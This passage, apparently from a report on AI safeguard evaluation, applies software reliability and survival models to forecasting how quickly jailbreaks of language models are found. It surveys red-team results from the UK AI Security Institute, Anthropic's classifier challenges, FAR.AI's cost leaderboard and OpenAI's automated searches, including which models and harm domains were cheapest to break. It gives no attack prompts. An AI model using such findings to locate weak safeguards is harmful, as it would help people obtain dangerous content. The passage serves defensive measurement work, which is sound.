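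Twelve discoveries are also too few to establish that the rate fell at all. If each jailbreak had been equally likely to turn up in either half of the bounty, a split at least as uneven as 8 and 4 would occur 39% of the time. At a constant rate of 0.06 an hour, participants would find 60 jailbreaks by 1,000 hours. The Alhazmi–Malaiya model adds more possibilities because it has three constants, so many S-shaped curves pass through the same two counts.

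Models fitted to real data can disagree much more widely. Alhazmi and Malaiya fitted several models to the 88 vulnerabilities then known in Windows XP. The S-shaped curve implied an eventual total of about 108 and Goel–Okumoto about 5,629, yet both passed the same statistical test of fit. Goel–Okumoto gave almost exactly the same total for Windows 95 and for Red Hat Linux 6.2, which suggests that the fitting procedure had hardly moved from its starting value. When flaws are found at a nearly steady pace, the data determine the initial discovery rate, ab, but barely constrain the eventual total, a.

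### Why hard flaws keep the rate from collapsing

The two forecasts differ mainly because of how they treat difficult flaws. Suppose searchers find a flaw at rate λ per hour. It is still hidden after t hours with probability exp(−λt), so it contributes λ × exp(−λt) to the expected discovery rate at that time. By then, searchers have found most of the flaws with rates far above 1/t. Flaws with rates far below 1/t are mostly still hidden, but so hard to find that they add little. Most discoveries around hour t therefore involve flaws whose rate is near 1/t.

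Now suppose every tenfold range of difficulty contains the same number of flaws. There are then as many with rates between 0.01 and 0.1 an hour as between 0.001 and 0.01. Between hour 100 and hour 1,000, the search moves on to flaws that are equally numerous but ten times harder to find, so the total rate falls by a factor of ten. In symbols, the density of flaws at rate λ is k/λ, where k is a constant, and the total discovery rate is

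∫₀^∞ λ × (k/λ) × exp(−λt) dλ = k/t

If the discovery rate is k/t, every tenfold increase in total search yields k × ln 10, or about 2.3k, new flaws. Searching from hour 100 to hour 1,000 finds as many flaws as searching from hour 10 to hour 100, but takes ten times as much work.

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, used this kind of argument to explain a puzzle in software testing. The chance that any one bug survives testing should fall exponentially, but in IBM's mainframe operating systems the chance that test number t would fail had declined only as k/t, where k is a constant. They borrowed methods from thermodynamics to argue that large systems should behave this way over a wide range of t, under fairly general assumptions. Their result matches safety engineers' rule of thumb that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing before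 anyone can expect it to run 10,000 hours between failures.

The Musa–Okumoto rate also approaches 1/(dt) once t is large. It is exactly what a mixture of flaws would produce if their density were 1/(dλ) with an exponential cutoff for the very easiest ones. The statistician Bev Littlewood developed a more flexible model in which the flaws' rates follow a gamma distribution, a family of curves whose spread depends on a shape parameter, α. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, used the same family. With N flaws and a scale parameter β, the expected discovery rate is

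h(t) = Nαβ/(1 + βt)^(α + 1)

When α is close to zero, the flaws differ enormously in difficulty and the discovery rate eventually falls roughly as 1/t. When α is 1, it falls as 1/t². As α grows while the average difficulty stays the same, the flaws become nearly identical in difficulty and the formula approaches Goel–Okumoto. The choice between forecasts of 16 and 24 jailbreaks therefore depends largely on how much the jailbreaks differ in difficulty. They probably differ a lot, because some take minutes to find and others take many hours of expert work, and this favors the higher forecast.

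The 1/t rule has a poorer record when analysts apply it to calendar time. Anderson turned it into a vulnerability discovery model, but Alhazmi and Malaiya found that it fitted none of the three operating systems they tested. One reason is that k/t is infinite at release, whereas real discoveries often start slowly because a new product has few users. The derivation also assumes a steady stream of tests, but the number of people examining an operating system varies greatly over time.

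### A ceiling on the discovery rate

Bishop and Bloomfield avoided having to know the mix of easy and hard flaws by assuming the worst possible one. A flaw's contribution, λ × exp(−λt), is largest when λ = 1/t, and at that point it equals 1/(et), where e ≈ 2.718. No flaw of any difficulty can contribute more. If the software started with N flaws, then

h(t) ≤ N/(et)

Suppose a model's safeguards had 50 jailbreaks at release, and people have searched for 1,000 hours, with every discovery fixed. The expected discovery rate is then at most 50/2,718, or 0.018 an hour, which is one discovery every 54 hours. Similar reasoning limits how many more they should find if they search for another 1,000 hours. If a flaw has probability x of still being hidden at hour t, it has probability x² of still being hidden at hour 2t. The chance of finding it in between is x − x², which cannot exceed 1/4. The second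 1,000 hours should therefore uncover at most 12.5 of the original 50 on average.

The actual rate reaches the ceiling only if every flaw has a rate of exactly 1/t. Bishop and Bloomfield calculated that if the flaws are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude in difficulty, the true rate is about 4.2 times lower than the ceiling. They also compared the ceiling with failure records from several systems, including a telephone exchange called Tropico-R, which sometimes ran more than ten times longer between failures than the theory guaranteed. After long use it also had some less reliable periods, apparently because newly installed exchanges had different settings or patterns of use that activated new faults. A deployed AI model might also become less reliable for a time when it reaches a new group of users.

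If each fault has to cause d failures before programmers diagnose and correct it, the ceiling rises to Nd/(et). A developer that notices only one in five uses of a jailbreak would face a ceiling about five times as high. Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* derives a less pessimistic ceiling by assuming that failure rates follow a log-normal distribution. Their *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* extends the theory to the survival function.

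The theory is hard to apply to jailbreaks because it needs N, the number of faults, as an input. Software engineers can estimate N from a program's length, because similar programs tend to have similar numbers of faults per thousand lines. A language model's learned behavior has no lines of code, so developers can't estimate N this way. They can use the ceiling to work out how quickly 50 jailbreaks might be found, but not whether there are 50 or 5,000.

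### Does finding flaws use them up?

All these models predict that discovery slows as people find and fix flaws. In the mid-2000s, researchers disagreed about whether the discovery of security vulnerabilities slows in this way. The answer affected disclosure policy because disclosing vulnerabilities also helps attackers. That help to attackers may be justified if each repair leaves noticeably fewer flaws for them to find, but it is much harder to justify if the supply of flaws is practically inexhaustible.

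Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, tested the idea with ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. He began with four products: Windows NT 4.0 (111 vulnerabilities), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). He fitted a straight line and a Goel–Okumoto curve to the number of vulnerabilities discovered in each quarter after release. Neither showed a significant trend for any product, and the Windows data were so irregular that the Goel–Okumoto fit failed.

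Rescorla also grouped vulnerabilities from many programs by the year they first appeared in released software. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discovery rate. When he pooled all 1,391 usable vulnerabilities, the rate fell with a time constant of 48.6 months, or a half-life of 2.8 years. His paper gives the half-life as 2.5 years in one place and about three and a half in another. Rescorla thought the pooled data overstated the decline, because recently released programs could not yet have old vulnerabilities to report. He concluded that he could not rule out a constant discovery rate.

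The FreeBSD data covered 39 vulnerabilities over about three years. In the best-fitting curve, the discovery rate halved roughly every two years, but the standard error was nearly as large as the estimate. The data were therefore compatible with a much steeper decline or with none, and do not show that the rate was constant.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD, a free operating system where they thought a decline was more likely. Its developers had long made security a priority, and their public archive recorded every code change. The archive let Ozment and Schechter trace each vulnerability to the version that introduced it, whereas ICAT often omitted older affected versions. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years and found that 87 had been present in the first version they studied.

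Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the 95% confidence intervals (43 to 73 and 18 to 38) do not overlap. A separate trend test found a statistically significant decline by the end of the sixth year. Ozment and Schechter then tried seven reliability growth models. Only Musa's logarithmic model, the Musa–Okumoto curve, met their standards for both fit and short-term prediction. Under that model, the discovery rate fell from 0.051 a day at the start to 0.024 at the end. Those figures imply that each discovery lowered the rate by just under 1%, compared with 11% in the invented bounty.

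They also used the model to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities. That percentage is hard to interpret because the logarithmic curve has no finite total. The decline in the rate is better supported than any estimate of how many vulnerabilities remained.

The two studies are closer than their conclusions suggest. OpenBSD's rate took 7.5 years to fall by about half, slower than the half-life Rescorla calculated from his pooled data. He could easily have missed a decline that gradual in his four products. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. They concluded that both had become less vulnerable over time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

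Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure search effort. The number of OpenBSD reports could have fallen because fewer vulnerabilities remained, because fewer people were looking, or both. Increased effort can also keep the number of reports high even as fewer flaws remain. The encryption library OpenSSL had few known vulnerabilities until the discovery of a severe one, Heartbleed, in 2014. Many more people then examined the code and found many more flaws. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked for diminishing returns in 292 vulnerability reports from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The number of people submitting fixes moved in proportion to the number of vulnerabilities fixed, so a change in the number of fixes would partly reflect a change in how many people were working on them.

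### How well do the formulas forecast?

A curve that fits past discoveries may predict future ones badly. Nguyen and Massacci (2013), in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, tested eight models on 30 major releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari. They fitted each model to the data available at successive points in a release's life, starting six months after launch, and checked its predictions for the next 3, 6 or 12 months. Most earlier studies had fitted a curve only once, to all the data available at the time.

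For a browser's first year, the best model was a straight line, which assumes that people find vulnerabilities at a constant rate. The Alhazmi–Malaiya curve did best from the 13th month to the 36th. Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto were possibly adequate, but only in the first year and for predictions three months ahead. Nguyen and Massacci rejected Anderson's 1/t model outright, along with a model Rescorla had tried in which the discovery rate changes linearly over time. Rescorla's model had fit Windows XP best in Alhazmi and Malaiya's comparison, so a good fit for one product was a poor guide to the fit for others. The later journal version, *An empirical methodology to evaluate vulnerability discovery models* (Massacci and Nguyen, 2014), again singled out the linear model.

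The straight line predicts well in the first year because a year is too short for the curve to bend much, but it has no finite total, so it cannot be used to count the flaws that remain. A developer with a few months of data could reasonably use it to plan how many staff it needs to handle next quarter's reports. The same data would not support an estimate of how many flaws will ever come to light. The longest forecasts in the browser tests covered only 12 months, whereas the bounty example extrapolated from 200 hours of search to 1,000.

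### Which assumptions hold for jailbreaks?

All of these studies examined software flaws. The idea of a finite pool of jailbreaks is doubtful, because the size of the pool depends on what counts as a separate jailbreak. Jailbreaks can be worded in practically unlimited ways but may exploit only a few weaknesses. Software researchers face a milder version of this problem. Nguyen and Massacci describe a security problem in Firefox 13 that has one entry in Mozilla's list of advisories but three each in its bug tracker and the National Vulnerability Database.

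A forecast of how many jailbreaks remain can depend on whether the developer counts jailbreaks or the weaknesses they exploit. Suppose the 8 jailbreaks found in the first half of the invented bounty exploit three weaknesses, and the 4 found in the second half exploit three others. The number of jailbreaks found falls by half, but the number of new weaknesses stays the same. The developer would need to decide what to count before the bounty begins, since it could otherwise choose the more reassuring count afterward.

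The models also treat discoveries as independent, but variations on a published jailbreak may arrive in bursts, which an analyst with little data can easily mistake for a trend. Ozment and Schechter merged closely related vulnerabilities reported within a few days of each other to address this. A developer could do the same, but its forecast would then count groups of jailbreaks, and an attacker needs only one jailbreak in a group to work.

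A falling count of new jailbreaks is evidence of stronger safeguards only if the developer has fixed the ones people reported. If a developer leaves its safeguards unchanged until a bounty ends, participants will still report fewer new jailbreaks as they use up the easier ones, and a Goel–Okumoto curve might fit the counts perfectly. But all the reported jailbreaks will still work, so a newcomer will be as likely to find one as on the first day.

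Repairs can also fail or create new weaknesses. Brady and colleagues mention a version of the equations in which each discovery removes only 0.85 of a bug on average. Suppose each repair works with probability p and adds an average of q new flaws that are as easy to find as the old ones. The pool then shrinks by an average of p − q per discovery, and the expected number of discoveries before it is empty rises from a to a/(p − q). With the bounty's total of 16 and invented values of 0.8 for p and 0.3 for q, the developer would expect 32 discoveries. If q is at least as large as p, the pool never runs out.

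According to Brady and colleagues, many software companies limit this problem by rerunning automated tests after each change. AI developers can likewise rerun every known jailbreak after an update, although untested variants could still get through.

Search effort is easier to measure in a bounty than in ordinary use, because the organizer can ask participants to record their hours. Alhazmi and Malaiya say that an earlier model of theirs, which used effort in place of calendar time, fitted very well but needed data that are hard to collect. Recorded hours also don't account for differences in skill. The most skilled participants might collect the early rewards and leave, which would make the yield fall even if plenty of jailbreaks remained. Brady and colleagues observed that testers soon reach diminishing returns, yet someone else who takes over the "tested" software often finds important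 bugs quite quickly. A flattening curve may therefore mean that one group has run out of ideas.

Finally, flaw discovery models require a system that stays the same apart from repairs. Nguyen and Massacci analyzed each browser release separately because successive versions of Firefox could differ in 30% or more of their code, and combining versions produced a trend that no single version had. Ozment and Schechter could track old flaws through 15 versions of OpenBSD because at least 61% of the code in the last version was unchanged from the first. Retraining a language model can alter its behavior throughout, so a developer has no equivalent way to separate old weaknesses from new ones. A developer that replaced its model every four months would also have too little data on each one to meet Nguyen and Massacci's standard for fitting a curve, which was at least six monthly counts. They considered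 weekly counts too erratic.

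## How much effort does it take to find a jailbreak?

Forecasting jailbreak discoveries requires a record of search effort, and the best records come from deliberate tests. Testers have measured effort in hours of expert work, combined hours of large groups, dollars, and turns of conversation. They also define success differently, so results of seven hours in one test and 3,700 hours in another don't necessarily mean that one safeguard is hundreds of times stronger.

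### Hours of expert work

In the UK AI Security Institute's two tests on biological misuse, described earlier, an expert red teamer searched for a universal jailbreak that made the system comply with a high proportion of harmful requests. This took 10 minutes on the first system and just over 7 hours on the second, released six months later, a roughly 40-fold increase. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well. The institute measured compliance, which doesn't establish that the answers were accurate or that a novice could have used them.

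The gap exists partly because the first system's weakness was already public, so the 10 minutes include the time to apply a known method but not the time someone else had spent discovering it. An attacker would also benefit from that earlier work, so 10 minutes is a fair measure of how exposed the system was that week.

A single search time is also a poor estimate of the average. Suppose each search succeeds at a constant rate, so that search times follow an exponential distribution. With one time per system, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the average times is about 1 to about 1,600. The newer system was very probably harder to break, because two equally strong systems would produce a gap this large in its favor only about 2% of the time. But the figure of 40 is too uncertain to predict the improvement over the next six months.

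Davies, who leads this kind of testing at the institute, gave further comparisons in his talk. He called time a rough metric and said his team was working on better ones.

| What differed | Easier case | Harder case | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date (two systems, six months apart) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | 40 |
| Type of harm (same model) | 10 minutes | 5 hours, for biological misuse | 30 |
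| Developer (recent models) | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

The effort needed to find a jailbreak varies nearly as much between types of harm within one model as it does between the two generations. Some classifiers detect only one subject and don't protect against harmful requests about others. A company could therefore truthfully report that its model withstood an expert for five hours, even though jailbreaks for most other harmful requests took ten minutes to find. Any estimate of how long a safeguard lasts has to specify both the type of harm and the severity of the jailbreak.

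Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make models much harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, with how often they withstood attacks collected in a public competition. Those scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the longer search times mainly to the money and work that companies have put into safeguards. If he is right, a developer can't assume that its next model will be harder to jailbreak unless it keeps investing in safeguards.

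In April 2026, the institute reported that its experts had taken six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for cyber misuse. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. That is a demanding standard, although it covers only the queries OpenAI chose. The earlier record was slightly longer, at seven hours, but that search concerned biology rather than hacking, so the difference does not show whether safeguards had become weaker.

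### Anthropic's classifier tests

Anthropic has published total hours for large groups of people instead of times for individual experts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of these tests. Anthropic had trained the classifiers on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make a model protected by these classifiers answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for success, and nobody earned the full reward.

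That prototype also refused many harmless requests, which made it impractical to deploy. Such refusals matter when comparing search times, because a developer can always make jailbreaks harder to find by blocking more requests.

Anthropic then opened a less restrictive version to the public for a week in February 2025. The challenge had eight levels, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them completed every level, but only one did so with a universal jailbreak. That works out to about 925 hours of combined effort for each person who completed the challenge, and about 3,700 hours for the one universal jailbreak.

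These totals are far larger than the institute's seven hours because they add up many short searches. The average participant spent about 16 hours on the 2025 prototype and 11 hours on the public challenge, not much longer than the institute's expert spent on the stronger of its two systems. Many participants presumably tried the same familiar ideas, and most were probably less skilled than a full-time specialist. The totals can't show how long one determined expert would need, because few if any participants searched for hundreds of hours. Davies says his own team also found attacks on Anthropic's classifiers, which it reported and helped to fix.

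In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that red teamers had spent more than 1,700 hours on a newer design without finding a universal jailbreak. Even if this design were no stronger than the one in the public challenge, with one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a 1,700-hour search would find none about 63% of the time. The main advance may have been lower running costs and fewer refusals of harmless requests, since the new design was meant for everyday use.

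Anthropic's claim that testers had found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 does not rule out narrow ones. Anthropic and a tester who reports "a jailbreak" of the model may therefore both be correct. To tell whether the two reports conflict, a reader would need to know how many kinds of request the jailbreak worked on and how complete the answers were.

Fable 5's design makes successful jailbreaks harder to count. When its classifiers detect a request related to hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so a user can get a competent reply without bypassing any safeguards. Testers need to check which model replied, because an answer from Opus 4.8 doesn't give an attacker access to Fable 5's greater abilities.

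### The price of a jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured effort in dollars. They applied the same attacks to models from four companies. They combined 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. They chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer chose the other 500.

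To count as universal, a candidate jailbreak had to pass three rounds of testing in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. It had to work on at least 4 of 8 harmful requests, then on at least half of another 24, and finally on at least 75% of all 72 requests in the domain. The small first round rejects few good candidates, since one that works on exactly 75% of requests would fail it only about 3% of the time.

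| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Skill greatly affects the discovery rate per attempt. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Timm and colleagues found that the expert did best in the same domains as the random search, which suggests that experience helped the expert exploit known weak points more efficiently but did not reveal new kinds of weakness. The expert hadn't tailored the candidates to any particular model, so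 tailoring them might have raised the success rate further.

A newer version of a model wasn't always safer. The expert's candidates included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

#### What the dollar figures include

The averages of $58 and $278 are the query cost divided by the number of jailbreaks found. They exclude wages and the cost of building the toolkit, so they are useful mainly for comparing models. An attacker without the toolkit would need to spend more, and an attacker with the expert's experience might spend less.

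An average over dozens of jailbreaks also doesn't quite describe an attacker who needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for someone who tests candidates one by one and stops at the first success. This person screens each candidate on 8 requests and tests the promising ones on about 100. In simplified form, the estimate is

cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried before success

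The researchers increased the last factor when the successful candidates were similar. Ten variations on one idea help a searcher less than ten independent ideas do, because a model that resists the idea will probably resist every variation.

This estimate gives $206 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, while *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24, which appears to be the simple average. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by the average, but by the method behind the $206 figure it is the most expensive of the four domains where the random search succeeded. One possible reason is that many of the successful cyber candidates were near-duplicates.

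The cost also depends on the attacker's procedure. Someone who skipped the quick screening and tested every candidate thoroughly would spend $954 on Grok in cyber and about $6,200 on Gemini. The four models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the cost estimates.

#### What "over $14,000" means

The search found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Sol, so their true costs are right-censored. Timm and colleagues used a standard rule to calculate a lower limit. If the random candidates contained three universal jailbreaks on average, the chance of finding none would be exp(−3), or about 5%. They therefore assumed that the success rate was no higher than the rate that would yield three on average, which gives a minimum cost of $14,200.

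The $14,200 figure is described, with 95% confidence, as the least an attacker would have to spend. That is too strong, because the formula gives an average cost and some attackers will succeed for less. If the average were exactly $14,200 and success came at a constant rate per dollar spent, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within the first $1,420 and a 63% chance within the full $14,200.

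The limit also depends on how much testing the researchers did. They report the same $14,200 limit for Grok and Gemini in biology, where the random search also found nothing. More testing without a success would raise the limit even if the safeguards stayed the same, so the limit can't show whether Fable 5 is stronger than Sol.

Scoring errors make the biology results even less certain. Other AI models judged whether each response was harmful, and people checked 600 of those judgments. The automated judges wrongly counted 2% of the failures as successes, but they missed 24% of the real successes overall and 33% in biology. If they missed a third of every biological jailbreak's successes, even one that always worked would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. The judges probably missed mostly borderline answers, since they recognized ten biological jailbreaks of Grok 4.3. Still, the biology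 safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini may be weaker than their zeros suggest.

This problem is less serious for the companies whose models resisted everything. Human reviewers read 100 randomly selected responses from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. After resolving disagreements, they found no successful jailbreaks that the judges had missed.

### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

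FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13, 2026, and found no universal jailbreak. Days earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had reported that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing. The institute's experts often found them within hours. Some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, with little apparent loss of ability.

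Repairs may explain part of the difference. By the release date, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the particular jailbreaks the institute reported. But the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones, so repairs probably don't explain all of it.

The testers also had very different access. OpenAI let the institute read the exact wording of its policies and the reasoning of the AI system that monitored conversations. The institute could also see immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. FAR.AI used the ordinary commercial service, where testers learn much less about why an attempt failed.

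The institute's experts could also revise an attack after each failure, whereas Timm and colleagues fixed all of theirs in advance. Adam Gleave, one of the leaderboard's creators, said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that FAR.AI had deliberately not used the hardest possible test. FAR.AI's result shows that GPT-5.6 Sol resists fixed combinations of familiar techniques, while the institute's shows that well-informed experts who adapt their attacks can still get through.

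FAR.AI's $14,000 limit could be misleading as a general price. To convert the institute's hours into money, suppose an expert takes 10 hours at $200 an hour, both invented figures. The labor would cost $2,000, one-seventh of FAR.AI's limit for the same model. A real attacker would lack the institute's access and would probably take longer, but neither test measured how much longer.

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, or about 80 years on a single chip. The company measured success by how many tasks the jailbroken model completed in CyberGym, a collection of hacking exercises. With the safeguards' blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under the best jailbreak found, almost the same as without a jailbreak. With blocking on, it completed 10.0%, and after further repairs it completed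 none.

OpenAI called this jailbreak universal because it worked across different tasks, although the safeguards stopped it nine times out of ten. FAR.AI's 75% rule would exclude a jailbreak with that success rate. The tests aren't directly comparable, because completing a hacking exercise may take hundreds of steps while FAR.AI scored written answers. A 10% success rate could still help an attacker who can try many targets and needs to succeed against only one.

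Automated search could also make jailbreaks cheaper to find, even if the safeguards don't change. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, partly because running them across the whole test would have cost too much. As computing gets cheaper and the methods improve, attackers may be able to use them more widely. Developers can use them too, and OpenAI says it will keep running automated searches throughout the deployment.

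The leaderboard's July tests also predate the models released in September 2026. FAR.AI plans to update its results as new models appear. The change between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 is a good reason not to apply an old score to a new version.

### Turns within a conversation

Researchers have also applied survival analysis to effort within a single conversation. They often use the Cox model, which compares the hazard under different conditions:

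h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at turn t, x is 1 when some condition is present and 0 otherwise, and β is a constant estimated from the data. The hazard ratio is exp(β). With a hazard ratio of 2, a conversation that hasn't yet failed is twice as likely to fail at its next turn when the condition is present.

*Time-To-Inconsistency*, the study that counts turns until the first wrong answer, fitted such models to 36,951 turns from nine language models. Abrupt changes in meaning from one prompt to the next sharply increased the hazard of a wrong answer. A larger accumulated change over the conversation was associated with a lower hazard. This second result may partly reflect selection, since only conversations that have gone several turns without a wrong answer can accumulate much change. A wrong answer is not a jailbreak, so these results may not hold for dangerous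 requests.

Talokar and colleagues tested harmful requests on AI agents, which can use tools to carry out tasks, and used hazard ratios to compare attacks in different languages. Attacks in less widely used languages did not consistently succeed more often, contrary to what many earlier studies of chatbots had found. A developer therefore can't assume that a weakness in a chatbot will matter as much in an agent built on the same model.

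A hazard ratio also doesn't translate directly into a ratio of probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard is 1% a turn under ordinary conditions and 2% under some other condition. The chance that the safeguard has failed is then 18% or 33% after 20 turns, and 87% or 98% after 200 turns. For a sufficiently persistent attacker, doubling the hazard therefore makes little difference to whether they succeed and mainly makes them succeed sooner.

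The monthly hazard also depends on how often people try. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a month on a model with an 18% chance of failure per conversation, and 100 attempts on a model with a 33% chance. The more resistant model would have 180 failures a month and the weaker one 33. Account bans could reduce those numbers by stopping people before they start another conversation, but a study of isolated conversations can't measure that effect. Most of the 180 failures might also be narrow jailbreaks, so even an accurate count wouldn't give the monthly discovery rate for universal ones.

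## What does a clean test before release say about the whole deployment?

A test is clean when the testers search for a universal jailbreak and find none. This result rules out a high discovery rate but not a low one, and a low rate can still produce many discoveries if the deployment attracts far more search effort than the test did.

### The most that a clean test allows

Suppose people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate λ per hour of search. The chance of finding none in n hours is then exp(−λn), which shrinks as λ grows. The usual upper limit on λ is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

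exp(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a search of n hours would find at least one jailbreak more than 95% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n a 95% confidence bound. FAR.AI's limit of $14,200 came from the same rule, with dollars in place of hours.

For the 1,700-hour test of Anthropic's newer classifiers by Cunningham and colleagues, the bound is 3/1,700, or about 0.0018 universal jailbreaks an hour, which is one every 570 hours. Suppose the deployment attracts 10,000 hours of search a month (an invented figure), each as likely to yield a jailbreak as an hour of the test. The bound then allows up to 18 discoveries a month, with the first coming after less than two days on average.

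Eighteen is an upper bound, and the same clean test is also compatible with a rate of zero. The calculation assumes a constant rate, which a real deployment may not have.

Whether a test is clean depends on which event the testers are looking for. Cunningham and colleagues' red teamers found no attack that answered all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But after 30 hours, one of them found an attack that answered more than five of the eight in that much detail. The best estimate for this milder event is one discovery per 1,700 hours, and the 95% upper bound is about one per 370 hours. At 10,000 comparable hours a month, there would be about 6 discoveries a month and possibly as many as 27.

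### How much testing would a low lifetime risk require?

A developer might want to show that the chance of a universal jailbreak over the whole deployment is below 5%. If attackers and hobbyists will spend E comparable hours searching, the chance is 1 − exp(−λE), so λE can be at most −ln(0.95), or 0.051. A clean test of n hours shows only that λ is below 3/n. Combining the two gives

n = (3.00/0.0513) × E ≈ 58E

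The testers would need 58 times the search effort of the entire deployment. The table gives the multiple for other targets and the hours needed for a one-year deployment, using the invented figure of 10,000 hours a month.

| Target for the lifetime chance | Clean test effort, as a multiple of deployment effort | Clean hours for a one-year deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 4.3 | 0.5 million |
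| Below 20% | 13 | 1.6 million |
| Below 10% | 28 | 3.4 million |
| Below 5% | 58 | 7.0 million |
| Below 1% | 298 | 35.8 million |

Seven million hours is about 3,500 years of full-time work for one person. 1,700 clean hours would support the 5% claim only if the whole deployment attracted no more than 29 comparable hours of search.

The multiple is so large partly because it requires the target to hold even at the highest rate the test allows. A gentler method averages over all the possible rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the rate, which amounts to treating every rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability of t more hours without one is

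R(t) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

The observer therefore gives even odds that a system will last as long again as it already has without a bypass. After 1,700 clean hours of search, the probability of lasting another 10,000 is 15%, and the probability of lasting a year with 120,000 hours of search is 1.4%. Reaching 95% would take a clean test with 19 times as many hours of search as the deployment. That is a third of the stricter requirement, but still far more than any safeguard test so far has included.

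### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced this difficulty with computers that control aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, modeled a program that receives K inputs an hour, each with a probability p of causing a failure. The probability of a failure by time t is about 1 − exp(−Ktp). This is the same formula as for jailbreaks, with inputs in place of search hours.

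The target was a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.1 million years on a single test machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines running at once.

Reliability growth models did not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted one to the bugs that earlier researchers had found and fixed in an experimental program. To meet the target, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli add that if the failure rate changed over time, testers would have to estimate it separately for each period, which would require still more testing.

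The jailbreak target is much less extreme. A 5% chance over 120,000 hours is a rate of about 4 in 10 million per hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. The bound from 1,700 clean hours falls in their lowest class. But most of the hours in a jailbreak bounty come from people, while a flight-control test needs only machine time.

Automated search could supply millions of hours of testing, but it would raise other doubts. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, which shifted the uncertainty to whether the test environment was realistic and whether the program checking the results was correct. Automated jailbreak tests have both weaknesses. An hour of computing is not equivalent to an hour of expert search, and FAR.AI's automated judges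 missed about a quarter of the real successes.

Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers can reduce the testing they need by limiting how much a system is used. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test took a tenth of a second, their target would require 1.1 million years of testing for a program that handles ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that handles a single input a month. A flight-control system can't run that slowly, but an AI developer can restrict a dangerous capability to a small group of verified users. If this cuts the search effort in deployment by 90%, it also cuts the required testing by 90%.

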